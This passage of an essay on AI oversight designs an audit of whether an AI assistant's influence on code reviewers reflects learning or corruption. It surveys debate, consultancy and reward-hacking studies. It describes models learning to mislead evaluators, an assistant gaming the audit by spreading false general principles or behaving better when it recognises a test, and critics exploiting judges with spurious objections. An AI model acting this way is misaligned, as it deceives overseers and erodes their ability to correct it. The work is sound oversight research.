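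The company can still check the factual claims in the conversation and vary the order of the cases. It can also show her a customer whose wages arrive on Friday and are gone by Saturday, and ask whether she accepts what her principle implies for that customer. If she accepts it, nobody can mark her answer wrong. If she rejects it, she may give up the principle or decide that her sympathy misled her. Either choice would make her views consistent, so she can't choose between them on consistency alone.

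It would also help to have the assistant argue for collecting immediately with a random half of the reviewers, and argue with the other half that a company must leave customers enough to live on. If both groups move equally far and apply their new principles equally well, a reviewer's coherent change of mind is no evidence about which principle is right. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, AI moved belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts in both directions, so this result is a realistic possibility. If one group moves further, that is at best slight evidence for its principle, because some bad principles are easy to argue for.

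Stable verdicts aren't proof of learning either. When a commenter asked whether philosophers would do better if they knew about order effects, Schwitzgebel said that their answers might stabilize without tracking the moral truth. Another commenter suggested that moral intuitions may be incoherent, and Schwitzgebel agreed. If they are, any consistent principle must overrule some of them, and a reviewer with a few conflicting verdicts may have noticed something that a more consistent colleague has explained away.

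The company can at least tell her how her view came about, including the order of the cases and that the same assistant talked her colleagues into the opposite principle. She may then withdraw her new verdict, or keep it and answer the argument her colleagues heard. If she keeps it and answers them, her verdict is a considered opinion, and people who disagree can examine her reasons.

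## Running the comparison in AI oversight and judging the result

Researchers who study human oversight of AI usually measure whether a judge gets the right answer on the case under discussion. They often compare *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them, with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for a single answer. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. The payment reviewer is also in that position, although her assistant chooses which answer to argue for and should be right more than half the time.

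### Experiments on debate and consultancy

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) compared the two arrangements on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge rated one claim true or false, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and rated the claim again. The table gives the judges' accuracy over 448 sessions of each arrangement.

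| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for right and wrong consultants. The share of sessions in which the judge agreed with the consultant rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. The consultant therefore changed verdicts by about the same amount in both cases.

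In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic consultant, which chose its own answers and was right 75% of the time. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after talking to the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI. Participants who first read AI-written arguments for both answers did no better overall than the others, though in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate where the AI was wrong.

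In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, rated their confidence in it, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and rated their confidence again. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The half who also received AI-written suggestions about what to check scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about other ways of helping overseers.

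In earlier work, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to produce outputs that a stand-in for human evaluators would rate highly. People then had three minutes to check each answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. The training barely made the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the two reading experiments, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

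Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar problem when a weaker AI judged the outputs. They trained a model on mathematics problems, and its accuracy eventually fell while the judge's approval kept rising. When they trained the model to criticize its own solutions in front of the judge, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%.

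### Adding undiscussed cases

None of these experiments tested whether people's verdicts changed on related cases they had not discussed, but the researchers could easily add such cases. Rahman and colleagues' judges each took part in several sessions. If a judge discussed one claim about masks and later gave a first verdict on another, that verdict could already show carryover from the earlier session. The experimenters would need to randomize the order of claims and include judges who had not discussed masks.

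One of Recchia and colleagues' Lojban questions depended on the difference between the words for weeping and screaming. They could later show the same person a new sentence that depends on those two words, without an AI answer. Wen and colleagues could ask their evaluators to check human-written programs before and after reading the trained model's work, to see whether reading it made them worse at spotting errors elsewhere.

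Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on a question that the debate had not discussed. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific topics, such as supersonic airliners, with ten subtopics each. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One group saw the same pair both times, and its accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group's second pair came from a different subtopic. Its accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

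Carro and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that the benefit appears to transfer. They base it on both groups finishing at about the same level, but the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to 13 points. The second pair may also have been easier than the first, and nobody judged it without reading a debate. The debaters had to argue from a general position, such as that supersonic airliners once flew, so a judge could have taken the second answer almost directly from the debate. Because the first group started unusually low, some of its gain may be regression to the mean. Carro and colleagues could address most of these problems by asking everyone about both pairs before and after the debate, and by giving another group a debate on a different topic.

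### One audit from start to finish

The audit below follows the running example and uses the earlier guesses about how much people and cases vary. It needs 200 overseers, so the payment company runs it with three other firms whose reviewers use the same assistant. Each firm supplies fifty reviewers and randomly assigns half to be exposed overseers and half to be reference overseers. Engineers write a separate set of sixty changes for each firm, thirty about resending and thirty about rounding, all for one test copy of a payment system. They run every change to see whether it is safe. As before, nine of the thirty resending changes in each set keep resending for too long to be safe.

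| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers sort and test the changes. An outside auditor receives the plan, the piles and the thresholds. |
| 1 | Everyone judges their sixty changes alone. A random half also answer questions about how they link each verdict to its consequences. The firms then draw lots. |
| 2 | Exposed overseers discuss ten resending changes with the assistant, in random order. Reference overseers do ordinary work for the same time. |
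| 3 | Everyone answers six probe questions, judges the sixty changes again, and judges twenty new rounding changes. |
| 4 | An analyst who knows the groups only as A and B calculates the results. |

The auditor randomly labels each of the twenty new changes as the AI's work or a colleague's. No one sees the assistant's recommendations in weeks 1 and 3. Recchia and colleagues warn of an "implicit consultancy effect", in which evaluators who know or can guess a model's answer lean towards it before they start checking.

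Each overseer spends about 23 hours judging at ten minutes a change, the limit Wen and colleagues set for programs. The whole audit takes nearly 5,000 hours, so the firms might run it once a year or before adopting a very different assistant, but not every month.

The firms choose these thresholds in week 0:

| Measure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Net change on related cases, and separately on unrelated cases | Negligible if the 90% interval lies within 8 points of zero. Otherwise, spread if the 95% interval excludes zero. Otherwise, undecided. |
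| Approvals of unsafe related changes | Alarm if the net rise is 5 points or more |
| New changes under the AI's name | Trust if approvals, relative to reference overseers, are at least 5 points higher than under a colleague's name |
| Probe questions | Report the propagation ratio, with no threshold |

The net change on related cases has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it counts as negligible below about 4 points and as spread above about 5. The alarm for unsafe changes doesn't require statistical significance, because missing a real problem there would do serious harm. The estimate behind the alarm has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a harmless assistant would set it off about 7% of the time, and one that really raised unsafe approvals by 10 points would do so about 93% of the time.

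Only the analyst and the auditor see individual verdicts. If managers could see them, reviewers might repeat their old answers to avoid looking inconsistent. Managers and reviewers receive the group results. The assistant's developers learn which thresholds it passed, but not the cases or the estimates. The firms keep verdicts influenced by the assistant out of its training data until they decide what to do with them.

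### Reading an ambiguous pattern

Suppose approvals rise on related cases and rise slightly on unrelated ones. The overseers may have learned the principle, or they may only have come to trust the AI more. If this pattern has a probability of 0.3 when overseers have learned the principle and 0.2 when they only trust the AI more, a company that began with even odds should now put the probability of learning at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. The expensive study has raised its estimate by only 10 percentage points.

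The label test provides more evidence. Suppose overseers approve no more often under the AI's name than under a colleague's in 80% of cases if they have learned, and in 30% if they only trust the AI more. The known-answer test checks whether overseers approve more of the safe changes without approving more of the unsafe ones. Suppose they pass it 60% of the time if they have learned and 10% if they only trust the AI more.

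| Label test | Known-answer test | Probability of learning |
|---|---|---|
| No extra approvals for the AI | Pass | 96% |
| No extra approvals for the AI | Fail | 64% |
| Extra approvals for the AI | Pass | 72% |
| Extra approvals for the AI | Fail | 16% |

These calculations leave out a third explanation, that overseers sincerely adopted a false principle. Such overseers would treat everyone's code alike and pass the label test as easily as those who had learned. Suppose the company starts by thinking all three explanations equally likely, and a false principle produces the original pattern as often as learning does. If the overseers pass the label test, learning and a false principle each have a probability of 44%, and trust has a probability of 11%. Only the known-answer test can distinguish learning from a false principle. If overseers with a false principle pass it 5% of the time, a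 pass raises the probability of learning to 89%.

The two tests also involve the same people, so multiplying their results may overstate the evidence. Every likelihood here is a guess, but the company can estimate them by creating groups in which it knows the cause. Engineers could teach the true principle to one small group, show another the AI's good record on unrelated work, and teach a third a false principle that the company corrects afterwards. The company could then record how often each pattern appears in each group.

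### From the result to the next step

The company should also decide in advance what to do about each result. If more than one row applies, it should follow the most cautious one.

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Change on discussed cases only, and engineers confirm the facts behind it | Accept the new verdicts on those cases |
| Change on discussed cases only, with unconfirmed facts | Re-judge those cases without the AI |
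| Change on related cases, label and known-answer tests passed | Accept the new verdicts |
| Extra approvals under the AI's name | Re-judge without the AI and with authors' names hidden |
| Change on unrelated cases under either name | Bring in reference overseers to judge a sample |
| Change on related cases whose right answers nobody knows | Bring in reference overseers to judge them and look for objections |
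| Undecided | Bring in reference overseers to judge a sample of the changed verdicts |
| Approvals of unsafe changes up by 5 points or more | Suspend use of the new verdicts for approval and training |

Having the same reviewer judge the same change again without the AI works poorly. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study did their own research and became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. It is better to give the change to a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer. If no one else is available, the reviewer can judge a parallel version of the change some weeks later.

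The company could also have a second AI argue against the first, as in debate. Rahman and colleagues' results are encouraging, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, with AI judges, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The company should test a critic on changes with known answers before relying on it.

### The cost of being wrong in either direction

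Rejecting every changed verdict can let unsafe code through if reviewers have learned something. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 resending changes a year, of which 700 are safe. If reviewers learned the principle with its time limit, approvals might rise by 16 percentage points on safe changes and fall by 4 on unsafe ones. Accepting their new verdicts would then release 112 more safe changes and stop 12 more unsafe ones. If the assistant only made reviewers readier to approve, approvals might rise by 10 percentage points on all changes, which would release 70 more safe changes but also 30 more unsafe ones.

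Count a delayed good change as 1 unit of cost and an approved bad one as 20. Accepting real learning then gains 112 + 12 × 20 = 352 units, and accepting corruption loses 30 × 20 − 70 = 530. The company should accept the new verdicts if the probability of learning is above

530 / (530 + 352) = 60%

Even if a bad approval were a thousand times as harmful as a delay, the required probability would stay just over 70%, because blocking real learning also lets bad changes through.

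But the company can often wait. If it could settle the question in three months, it would lose only a quarter of the year's gain, or 88 units, by waiting. If corruption would otherwise go unnoticed for the full year, accepting the verdicts now requires a probability of 530 / (530 + 88), or 86%. The 60% reading is well below that threshold, and the 89% reading is just above it.

Training on the verdicts should meet a stricter standard than using them to approve code. An engineer can withdraw a bad change, but it is hard to find everything a model learned from a bad verdict. The company loses little by adding verdicts to the training data later. It should also tell reviewers why it is holding their verdicts back. Otherwise they may stop asking for help with cases they can't judge alone.

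### When reference overseers run out

The audit needs 100 people who haven't discussed resending with the assistant, and there may be none left once all the reviewers use it every day. New employees could fill the gap only slowly. A firm that hires twenty reviewers a year and keeps a random half of them off the assistant for six months will have about five reference overseers at a time. Four such firms would have about twenty, still short of the 100 needed. They would also be comparing beginners with experienced staff unless the reviewers who discuss resending with the assistant were new employees too.

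A reviewer who has never discussed a topic can still serve as a reference overseer on it, but the comparison won't detect any general rise in trust. To measure that rise, the firms could hire outside reviewers for a few days each year.

Reference overseers' knowledge can also become outdated. If the bank starts keeping labels for a week, reviewers may learn this from the assistant while reference overseers, who work without it, go on rejecting changes that are now safe. The audit would then count a correct update as the assistant's influence. The company should give reference overseers the same factual announcements as everyone else and regularly test them on changes that engineers have recently checked. If the tests show that their knowledge is out of date, their verdicts no longer show what a well-informed reviewer would think without the AI.

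### An assistant selected for passing the audit

The audit becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose or train its assistant. Suppose the company tests ten versions, none of which affects approvals of unsafe changes, and keeps the one with the best result. By luck alone, that version will appear to lower those approvals by about 5 points. The company should test that version again on new overseers and new cases before believing the result.

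Training an assistant on the result would be worse. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, it learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. If a company rewards an assistant for changes in reviewers' verdicts that spread to related cases, the assistant may learn to argue from general principles, true or not. "Banks ignore repeated payment requests" is easier to remember and apply than "this bank ignores repeated requests for a day", so it should spread to more cases. Reviewers who heard it would have high propagation ratios and little exposure-specific change.

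Known-answer cases near the limits of a principle make this harder, because an assistant that leaves out the time limit will lead overseers to approve more unsafe changes. But if engineers reuse the same limits each year, the assistant may learn to mention only those. They should write new cases for every audit, take some from recent incidents, and include principles the assistant has never encountered in an audit. The auditor can also sample ordinary work conversations, in case the assistant argues more carefully when it recognizes a test.

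A critic can also learn to exploit the judge, so adding one does not remove the problem. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful objection. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics exploited the judge with spurious objections. A company that adds a critic should therefore also audit the critic's effect on reviewers, including whether they start rejecting safe changes that nobody discussed.
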